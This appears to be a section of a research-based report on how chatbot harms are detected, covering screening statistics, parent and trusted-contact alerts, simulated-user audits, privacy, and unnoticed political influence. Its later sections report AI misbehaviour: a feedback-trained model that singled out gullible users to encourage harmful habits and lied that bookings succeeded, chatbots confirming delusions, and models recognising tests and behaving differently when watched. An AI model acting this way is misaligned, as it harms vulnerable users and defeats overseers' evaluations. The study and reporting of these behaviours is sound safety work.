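Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her brother starts by talking to the chatbot for 20 minutes each evening, and the time grows by 3% a week. After a year she spends 93 minutes an evening with it, although no single week added as much as three minutes. If someone asks whether her use is normal, she will probably think of recent weeks, and by that standard it is. To notice the change, she would have to remember an ordinary evening from a year ago. People remember their old opinions badly, and an old routine that nobody wrote down may be no easier to recall.

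Questionnaires don't remove this problem, because people asked whether they use a chatbot too much have to decide what counts as too much. Recruitment adds to it. Researchers who study forums about quitting find people who have already recognised a problem, while those who study #keep4o find people who have heard their attachment called dependence and rejected the label. People who have never wondered about their use have little reason to post in either place. A general survey can reach them, but they will report no problem.

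In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used people's chat histories to test how well they knew their own chatbot use. They studied reliance on chatbots for personal judgements, such as when Claude users asked whether a partner was toxic. This overlaps with emotional dependence but is not the same. Fifty-two people donated histories containing about 140,000 prompts. The researchers used a language model to identify requests for the chatbot to interpret someone's feelings, judge right and wrong, make a personal decision or write a personal message. They did not count requests for options to consider or for help with editing.

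Participants underestimated how often they used chatbots in this way. When they saw a report on their own histories, many were surprised and unhappy, and said they intended to do it less. Before seeing the report, they might have sincerely said in a survey that they were satisfied with their use. At least some of this satisfaction therefore depends on users not knowing how often they use chatbots this way.

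The report may also have influenced participants' reactions, because it described their messages in the researchers' terms, and few people would like to be told that they treat a chatbot as an oracle. People who volunteer their chat histories may be unusually curious about their habits or unusually willing to change them. Cutting down is also harder than intending to, as the teenagers who kept reinstalling Character.AI had found.

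## Detecting harm without waiting for the user to report it

Chatbot companies hold many users' chat histories, like those that surprised the volunteers studied by Cheng, Lam and colleagues. The companies can search these histories for signs of harm without waiting for a complaint. Parents, doctors and outside testers can look for harm in other ways.

### Screening conversations

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated from users' conversations that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fell into more than one category. Sam Altman said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the estimates came to about 560,000 people for psychosis or mania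 and 1.2 million for each of the other two.

By September 2026, OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. At the 2025 rates, about 700,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania each week. But the rates may have changed, and OpenAI had warned that its estimates could shift significantly as its methods improved.

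These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. A man who has had bipolar disorder for 20 years and writes to ChatGPT during a manic week could count towards the 0.07% whether or not the chatbot made him worse. Screening also depends on what people type, so it could miss someone who has stopped sleeping and no longer speaks to his wife but writes only about prime numbers.

Rare conditions are hard to screen for, even when the signs are there. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one in 10,000 people, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 0.07% of a million users were affected, a screen that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 665 affected users and about 10,000 unaffected ones.

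| Hypothetical screen | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 665 | 9,993 | 10,658 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 989,307 | 989,342 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 6% of the flagged users are affected, because the unaffected group is so large that 1% of it far outnumbers all the affected users.

False alarms could distort the prevalence estimates too. A screen that wrongly flagged about one in 1,400 healthy users would produce a rate of 0.07% even if nobody were ill. OpenAI did not give an error rate for its screening in its announcement, though it acknowledged that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly.

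Human reviewers can remove many false alarms. If they read all 10,658 flagged conversations in the example, confirmed 90% of the real cases and dismissed 95% of the others, they would be left with about 1,100 people, a little over half of them affected. But with a billion users, they would have to read more than ten million conversations. At ten minutes each, that would take about 44,000 people a full working week. A stricter screen would reduce the work but miss more people who are ill. Golin, a critic interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, wanted to know how many chats OpenAI reviews each day and how many people review them.

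How much a false alarm matters depends on how the company responds. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, offers crisis hotlines and suggests breaks. A novelist whose paranoid narrator triggers the detection system might find these responses annoying, but she would have more reason to object if the company contacted her family.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

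OpenAI introduced safety alerts for parents in September 2025 and a similar feature for adults in May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the adult version, in which a user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, without giving details of the chat.

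Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced a similar system in July for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. A person checks every conversation the software flags, and if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. The company is also building a way to contact emergency services about Meta AI users of any age who seem to be at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals in 2025.

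An alert can give a family information they had no other way to get. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but at first they thought her job search was the cause. She died by suicide before Trusted Contact existed.

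None of these systems is meant to catch delusions. OpenAI's alerts for adults cover only self-harm, its alerts for parents also cover eating disorders, and Meta's cover suicide and self-harm. If James had named his wife as his contact, his attempt to free the chatbot would not have triggered an alert to her unless he had also written about hurting himself.

Trusted Contact also helps only people who set it up beforehand. When NPR (2026) tested it in September, a producer who opened a new account saw no mention of it, and ChatGPT's voice mode first suggested that she might be thinking of another app. The feature did not yet work in voice mode. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

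Choosing a contact early makes sense for people whose judgement may fail later. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that people in her support groups wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may be reluctant to name anyone. Users can also remove their contact at any time, even during a crisis. Lockman wants to see research on the feature's effects before she believes it saves lives.

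Outside testers have found the alerts for parents unreliable. In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, found that OpenAI's alerts took at least 24 hours to arrive, according to Engadget. The nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts again after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts came. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and inferred that the system relies more on accumulated history than on the seriousness of a message. OpenAI replied that the research was probably flawed and that the testers may have started before all the controls were active, according to WHYY's *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable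 risk’ to youth safety*.

That October, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, tested four pairs of linked accounts in different countries. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that the British and Irish parent accounts got a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian ones had received nothing at least five days after the test ended. The researchers had waited at least a day after linking the accounts, so a delay in activating the controls is a less likely explanation for the missing warnings. The two quick alerts are also evidence against the theory that the system needs weeks of history. OpenAI objected that the group's methods did not reflect normal use, according to Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente”*.

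Four pairs are too few to estimate how often alerts fail, but the two sets of tests show that a parent who has received no alert can't assume all is well.

### Questions from clinicians

Doctors and therapists can ask patients about chatbots, as Pierre and his colleague Karthik Sarma recommend in the article from UCSF. Patients can answer without having recognised any influence. The Danish outpatients whom Nielsen and colleagues studied described their delusions quite fully to an interviewer, and a patient might likewise describe a conversation with a chatbot while believing everything it said. A doctor would probably learn more by asking what the patient and the chatbot talk about, and how late at night, than by asking whether the chatbot has done any harm.

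The questions take little time, and they might have helped Jim, whose doctors took months to connect his illness with Grok. If clinics asked every patient these questions at every visit, the notes would also provide the baseline that researchers lacked when they searched hospital records in Denmark and Tennessee.

But clinicians can ask only the people who come to see them, and some patients won't tell them. Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist. Sarma acknowledges that patients sometimes worry their doctor will judge them.

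Sarma, Pierre and researchers at Stanford are planning a study of patients' chat logs. Sarma hopes it will reveal markers of an approaching crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents.

A marker that works well among patients could still do badly among the public. Suppose one in five patients in such a study is in crisis, and a marker has the same error rates as the hypothetical screen above. Among 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag 190 and wrongly flag eight, so 96% of its flags would be right. Only about 6% would be right among ChatGPT's users, because real cases are far rarer there. The researchers would therefore need to test any marker on ordinary users' logs before a company relied on it.

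### Testing chatbots with simulated users

Testers can also examine the chatbot without waiting for a real person to be harmed. Usually one language model plays a vulnerable user, the chatbot under test replies, and people or software grade the replies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Veith Weilnhammer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, which is probably the largest audit of this kind by clinical researchers. It included 810 conversations between nine chatbots and 30 simulated users with problems such as mania, psychosis or depression.

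Concerning chatbot replies were widespread but significantly less common in newer models, according to the University of Oxford. The risk often grew gradually, as replies that seemed supportive reinforced the user's particular weakness. When the researchers replaced a single bad reply early in a conversation, the rest of the conversation went better. They deliberately chose difficult situations, so their results don't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

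A chatbot may also behave differently in a test than it does for the public. Researchers mostly test models through an API, which lets programs send messages automatically, while the public uses an app or website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. A model played someone drawn to conspiracy theories, grand ideas or other delusional themes in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For half of these, research assistants pasted every message into ChatGPT by hand.

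Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, which behaved slightly worse there than through the API. The same API model reversed its behaviour within two months, so a good result can soon go out of date. The study's two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours they rated.

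Simulated users may be too easy for chatbots to deal with. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones and found that simulated users tend not to cause the communication problems that real users do, which could make chatbots look better than they are. Those conversations were about practical tasks, but a model playing someone with psychosis could have the same fault.

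*DelusionEval* avoids this by using messages from real users' logs. At each point in a conversation, the chatbot under test reads everything up to the user's latest message and writes its own reply. But the next message comes from the original log, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the user.

GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% for the chatbots in the original logs. This comparison exaggerates the progress because the researchers had picked those passages for their harmful replies. GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, had a rate of 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. Comparing GPT-5.4 with that figure is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

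A company that tested only short conversations would also miss the effect of conversation length. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm in users expressing suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

A user's delusions can also stop a chatbot from acting on distress that it has detected. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of simulated conversations in which the user was equally distressed but had a delusion in only one. The six models tested detected the distress about equally often in both, but were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the deluded user to help. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, Llama 3.3 70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%.

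Simulations don't intrude on anyone's privacy, and companies can run them before releasing a model. But they can only show that a chatbot is dangerous, so finding the people it has already affected requires another method.

### Privacy

Screening means software, and sometimes a stranger, reads conversations people thought were private. Users who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot, and someone in Rottenberg's position might then tell nobody. Teenagers also have good reasons to ask embarrassing questions without a parent finding out.

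Defenders of alerts point out that the contact learns only that self-harm came up, not what the user wrote, and that adults don't have to take part. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely and supports Meta's alerts, accepts that teenagers have a right to privacy but thinks parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm.

This addresses the worry about what relatives learn, but not about what the company keeps. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its users' chats are part of a package with an opening bid of $10 million. According to Brinsa, the bidder's deal depends on a court allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users for permission again. A company could screen messages as they arrive and delete them soon afterwards, which would leave less to sell. But researchers looking for early signs of illness need old conversations,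 so deleting them would make the screening harder to improve.

### Abusive or mistaken relatives

An alert can also reach the wrong person. If a girl writes about hurting herself because her father hits her, the warning may go to her father. Letting adults choose their own contact is a safeguard, but a controlling husband could insist that his wife name him and notice if she later removed him. Linking a teenager's account requires the teenager's permission, according to Common Sense Media, but a frightened teenager may not feel able to refuse.

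In a blog post quoted in eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, OpenAI defended false alarms by saying it is better to alert a parent than "to stay silent". That is reasonable if the parent will help, but silence may be safer if the parent is the danger. In that case, alerting a helpline or school counsellor would be better than alerting the parent or staying silent. Human review doesn't solve the problem, because the chat may not mention what happens at home.

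Well-meaning relatives can also respond badly. Because the message leaves out the details, a mother has to guess what her son meant, and she might take away his phone when he needs to talk. OpenAI includes a link to expert advice on handling such conversations but has published no evidence of how contacts respond.

### Treating unusual beliefs as illness

Many people hold beliefs that a screen could wrongly flag as delusions, such as that a dead brother can hear them or that a government is hiding alien spacecraft. Some users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had already seen outsiders treat their attachment as a symptom. Experts also find delusions hard to identify. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, raters trained in clinical psychology labeled the simulated users' messages, and their labels matched the intended ones well for distress (a weighted kappa of 0.81) but less well for delusions (0.57).

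One reply is that a company can respond to distress and danger without judging the belief itself. A woman who talks to her dead brother in her prayers and is otherwise well needs no help from OpenAI, but Pierre's patient needed it because she had not slept and thought ChatGPT was testing her.

This works better for alerts than for the chatbot's own replies. Aquilina and colleagues tried instructing models to assess the user's distress before answering. Under delusional framing, this did not improve safety or make the models confirm delusions less often. They confirmed delusions less often only when instructed to assess whether the user was delusional and work out how to respond. At least for weaker models, avoiding harm seems to require some judgement about the belief itself.

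If a chatbot mistakes a healthy person's belief for a sign of illness, the person gets an unwelcome, sceptical answer, which does fairly little harm. Telling the person's family or sending the police is much more serious, and a company should have evidence of danger before doing either, such as a plan to die or a decision to stop taking medication.

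## Whether subtler influence by more capable AI would be noticed

Screening and alerts look for people in danger. An assistant that slightly changed how millions of healthy people thought about taxes or immigration would put none of them in obvious danger, so these methods would miss it. The delusion cases give some reason to fear that everyone else would miss it too:

1. Relatives, doctors and journalists mostly caught cases with conspicuous signs, such as a hospital admission, a lost job or withdrawal from other people.
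2. A subtle influence on someone's opinions would produce no such signs.
3. People are poor witnesses to changes in their own opinions.
4. Onlookers may use the same AI and drift in the same direction, so they would see nothing odd in the person either.
5. A subtle influence could therefore reach a great many people without anyone reporting it.

### How well the steps hold up

The onlookers' reports to the Human Line Project support the claim about conspicuous signs, but relatives may notice more small changes than the reports suggest. A man who thinks his sister has become less forgiving since she started using ChatGPT, for example, has little reason to fill in a form about harm.

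Subtle influence has no dramatic signs, almost by definition, but friends may still notice it. The argument that they would overlook it extrapolates from illness to ordinary opinion. The Human Line reports and the psychiatric records concern people in crisis, so they can't show what a friend would notice about someone who had only become keener on a policy. Small changes of judgement can also lead to visible acts. The woman who quarrelled with her brother stopped answering his calls, and he noticed, though he probably would not have thought a chatbot was the reason.

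The experiments on school busing, spanking and biased writing assistants all tested ordinary opinions, so the claim that people miss changes in their own opinions doesn't depend on the delusion cases. However, the experiments exposed people to an influence only once, for minutes, and none followed anyone through a year of daily use. A person has fewer moments at which to notice a slow change, though friends have more chances to point it out.

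The possibility that onlookers would drift in the same direction has the least evidence. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT produced ideas more similar to one another's than people who used a creativity tool without AI. Each person's own ideas were about as varied as those of people using the other tool, so nobody could have noticed the effect from their own list. The paper also describes a study in which essays written with a language model were more alike, and the writers' essays remained more alike after they stopped using it. But a list of ideas or an essay may not express what someone believes.

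Suppose a husband and wife both rate their support for a policy at 40 out of 100, and a year of using the same assistant moves both to 45. Comparing their views wouldn't reveal the change, because they still agree. A friend who doesn't use the assistant and is still at 40 might notice a difference, but five points would be hard to pick up in conversation.

This happens only if the assistant pushes both of them the same way. Sycophancy often wouldn't, because the woman's chatbot takes her side and her brother's, if he consulted one, would probably take his. Each would then see the other becoming more unreasonable. A political lean built into the model would move them in the same direction. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, most larger models lean slightly to the left on average, but their leanings vary by issue and tend to reflect the ideology of their developers. Family members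 who use chatbots from different companies would therefore keep some contrast between their views.

### Two percentage points among a million users

Suppose an assistant raises support for a policy among its million users from 50% to 52%. The 20,000 extra supporters could be enough to decide a close vote, but nobody can tell who they are.

Their friends couldn't tell either. Someone who knew 100 of these users would know 52 supporters on average instead of 50, but in more than a third of such groups, chance alone would make the number differ from the average by five or more.

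Researchers could detect the shift by comparing users with similar people who had not used the assistant. A standard approximation gives the number of people they need in each group:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the share who support the policy and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 16 comes from two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists (the significance level). With p = 0.5 and d = 0.02, the formula gives 16 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or 10,000 people in each group.

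A study comparing two groups of 1,000 people, each about the size of an ordinary opinion poll, would detect a two-point shift only about one time in seven. Detecting a one-point shift would take 40,000 people in each group, because halving the shift quadruples the number of people needed.

### Why comparisons become harder

Researchers can't tell from a poll showing 52% support whether the assistant influenced opinion, because 52% is a normal level of support. They also need to know what support would have been without the assistant.

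An earlier baseline helps, but opinions also change for other reasons. Suppose support among users rises from 50% to 55% in a year. If it rises from 50% to 53% among similar people who don't use the assistant, events in the news probably explain three of the five points and the assistant the other two. Without data on non-users, researchers might attribute all five points to the assistant.

A baseline for each person also means a randomised study needs fewer people. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, for example, a study that adjusts for the earlier answers needs about 3,600 people per group instead of 10,000.

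As chatbot use spreads, there are fewer unexposed people to compare users with. Those who still avoid chatbots may differ from everyone else in age, income or attitude to technology. They are also partly exposed, because they read articles that other people wrote with AI and talk to colleagues who use it. If a chatbot moved its users by two points and, through them, moved non-users by one, comparing the two groups would show a difference of only one point. Researchers would need four times as many people to detect that difference as to detect the full two points, and they would underestimate the effect on users by half.

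Early baselines also become less useful over time. A survey from 2021 recorded what people thought before ChatGPT, but so much else has happened since then that it is hard to say which changes in opinion came from AI. The survey also contains no opinions on policies proposed since. People who grow up with chatbots will have no adult opinions from before they used them to serve as a baseline.

A company can still compare two versions of its own assistant by randomly assigning users to one or the other. This would show whether the new version changes opinions more than the old one, but not any influence the two share, since that would affect both groups equally. For a better baseline, researchers could survey a large group now about their opinions and AI use, then survey the same people again as new models appear.

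### Influence that lasts for years

Some researchers think people could fail to stop a much larger change than a shift in support for one policy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity might lose control of its future without a sudden AI takeover. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and audiences. If AI took over those roles, much of the pressure to serve people would disappear. For example, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

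Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice this and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". Their first reason is that companies that profit from replacing people could use their money to shape policy and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. People might see what is happening and still be unable to coordinate to prevent it.

They also give reasons why people might not notice the change. Nobody has ever lived in a society that could do without human labour and thought, so people may not realise how much this dependence protects them. This is the missing-baseline problem on a much larger scale. Prosperity could also hide the change, because the economy might grow quickly while people made fewer and fewer of its decisions.

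Culture could also flourish while people lost influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

There is some historical support for the claim that recognition can take years. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society became aware of online radicalisation and social media addiction slowly, over decades. They call such awareness "cultural antibodies", and expect AI to bring subtler versions of these problems faster than people can learn to recognise them. Their examples also give some reason for hope, since people did eventually recognise both problems. People noticed sycophancy much faster, discussing it publicly within days of OpenAI's April 2025 update.

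*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument about what could happen but does not measure whether it has begun. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled, people would have longer to notice what had changed. A two-point shift in opinion is also far from the loss of human control, and many small influences could just as well pull in different directions and cancel out.

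### Measuring influence without asking anyone

A controlled trial can detect influence that its participants don't notice. The largest so far on AI persuasion is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100, and most then talked to one of 19 language models that the researchers had told to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. Participants then rated the statements again, and the researchers compared the answers of those who had talked to a persuasive model with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

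The average shift was 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 if they initially disagreed. The points measure how much people agree, and someone who moves from 60 to 70 was already in favour, so the shifts don't translate directly into numbers of supporters.

In the trials, models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. How companies trained the models afterwards could make more difference. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the two were the same size. An update can therefore make an assistant considerably more persuasive without changing its name. These models are now old, and the pattern may not hold for current ones.

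This is strong evidence that researchers can measure influence without relying on users, but these researchers knew what to look for because they had chosen the issue and told the model which side to take. If a company unintentionally made its assistant favor one side of some issues, nobody would know which opinions to check. Researchers could test all 707 issues, but at the usual 5% significance level, opinions would appear to have shifted on about 35 of them even if none had. They would need a stricter threshold to avoid these false positives, and therefore more participants.

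Hackenburg and colleagues also tested deliberate persuasion in a paid survey, and say it is unclear whether people would choose such demanding political conversations in everyday life. To measure the effect of ordinary use, researchers would have to randomly assign people different assistants for months and ask them about many subjects.

Researchers could also pay some regular users to stop for a month and compare them with users who continued. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. If everyday influence faded at the same rate, the comparison would capture only about 60% of it, because the people who stopped would still show the rest.

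Testing the model costs less than testing its effect on people. A researcher can ask it the same political question a thousand times, in different wordings, and count which arguments it gives and which it leaves out. This could reveal a political bias before the company releases the model, although it wouldn't show how much the bias would change people's opinions.

### A model that treated a few users differently

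Such a test can fail if an assistant behaves badly with only a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024) that training could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user talked to a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs. In another, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed.

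When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users' harmful habits and lied that bookings had succeeded. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still singled them out when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

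Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original, and an onlooker would also have struggled to notice one. A woman who was worried about her husband's chatbot and tried it herself would probably get sensible advice and conclude that he was imagining things or had misled it. A tester who created 50 user profiles at random would have a 36% chance of including none from the susceptible 2%.

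Some remedies made the problem harder to see. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

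No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. They got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small and old by today's standards. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is in a commercial product.

OpenAI's April 2025 update, trained partly on user ratings, flattered so many users that people quickly complained. There might have been no complaints if it had flattered only one user in 50, and only users who enjoyed it.

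Hackenburg and colleagues later did something similar with real people. They trained a model to predict which replies would change participants' opinions, and had chatbots use its predictions to choose their replies. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Giving the chatbots personal information about participants added only 0.43 points on average, which suggests that tailoring arguments to individuals was not yet very effective. But a small minority could have been much more susceptible than the average suggests. If 2% of people moved more than 20 points further and nobody else was affected, the average would be about the same.

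### Models that recognise tests

Direct tests also rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does with the public. Newer models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which developers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects later versions always to recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course.

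Some evidence suggests that larger models are better at telling tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, researchers trained simple classifiers to distinguish test-like situations from ordinary ones based on models' internal activity. The signal was stronger in larger models, following a regular curve. But a model's internal activity can reflect the difference without affecting its behavior, so this doesn't show that larger models behave better in tests than elsewhere.

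Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. When an automated tester tried to get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to agree blindly with its politics, the model replied, "I think you're testing me", according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Anthropic then suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model behaved worse, though still at least as well as earlier Claude models. Part of its good behaviour in tests therefore came from recognising them. The tester in this example was checking for sycophancy, so a good score could have hidden a kind of influence that users are likely to miss.

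In September, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. More realistic tests help somewhat. Anthropic rewrote its test scenarios and screened out implausible ones, and both changes reduced how often models recognised a test.

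A model's ability to detect tests matters less for some kinds of influence than for others. A model that detects a test may avoid flattery, because flattery is an obvious thing to test for. A slight political lean in its choice of examples would probably appear in both tests and ordinary use, since nothing in training would have taught the model to treat the lean as a fault. Trials with ordinary users are also harder to detect than simulations. If a company randomly assigned versions of its assistant to real accounts and surveyed the users separately, the conversations would contain no sign of a test.

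### When unnoticed influence is objectionable

People usually don't notice when they pick up opinions from parents, friends and newspapers. One response to the whole argument is that unnoticed influence is ordinary, and is objectionable only when it misleads people or bypasses their judgement. Kulveit and colleagues concede that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, and that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. But they add that it is still possible to ask whether a cultural change leaves people better or worse off.

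On this view, the assistant's influence on the 20,000 new supporters should be judged by how it won them over. If it gave them accurate facts about the policy, including its costs, they may now have a better-informed opinion than before, and it hardly matters that they have forgotten where the facts came from. But it misled them if it left out the costs, and it bypassed their judgement if it made them feel clever for agreeing.

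The political persuasion trials fall in between. The models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts, which seems like an appeal to judgement. But about 19% of their factual claims were inaccurate, and Hackenburg and colleagues put the figure at about 30% for the most persuasive combinations. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were misleading, but they may not have been what persuaded people, because telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

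This distinction lets investigators check whether an assistant's claims are true and whether it left out the other side, without asking users what they noticed. It also means they don't have to treat every change of mind as harm.

But it is hard to apply to influence that works by directing attention. People could reject every suggestion from the biased writing assistants, but the suggestions still influenced what they thought about. Noticing is valuable here because text can be slanted even when every sentence is true, and people can correct for the slant only if they know about it, as they might when reading a newspaper whose politics they know.

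Newspapers and friends favor different sides, so their influences partly cancel out, whereas one company's assistant may favor the same side in millions of conversations. Even if the 20,000 new supporters all had sound reasons for their view and every user had noticed the influence, opponents could still object to a single company having the power to decide the vote.
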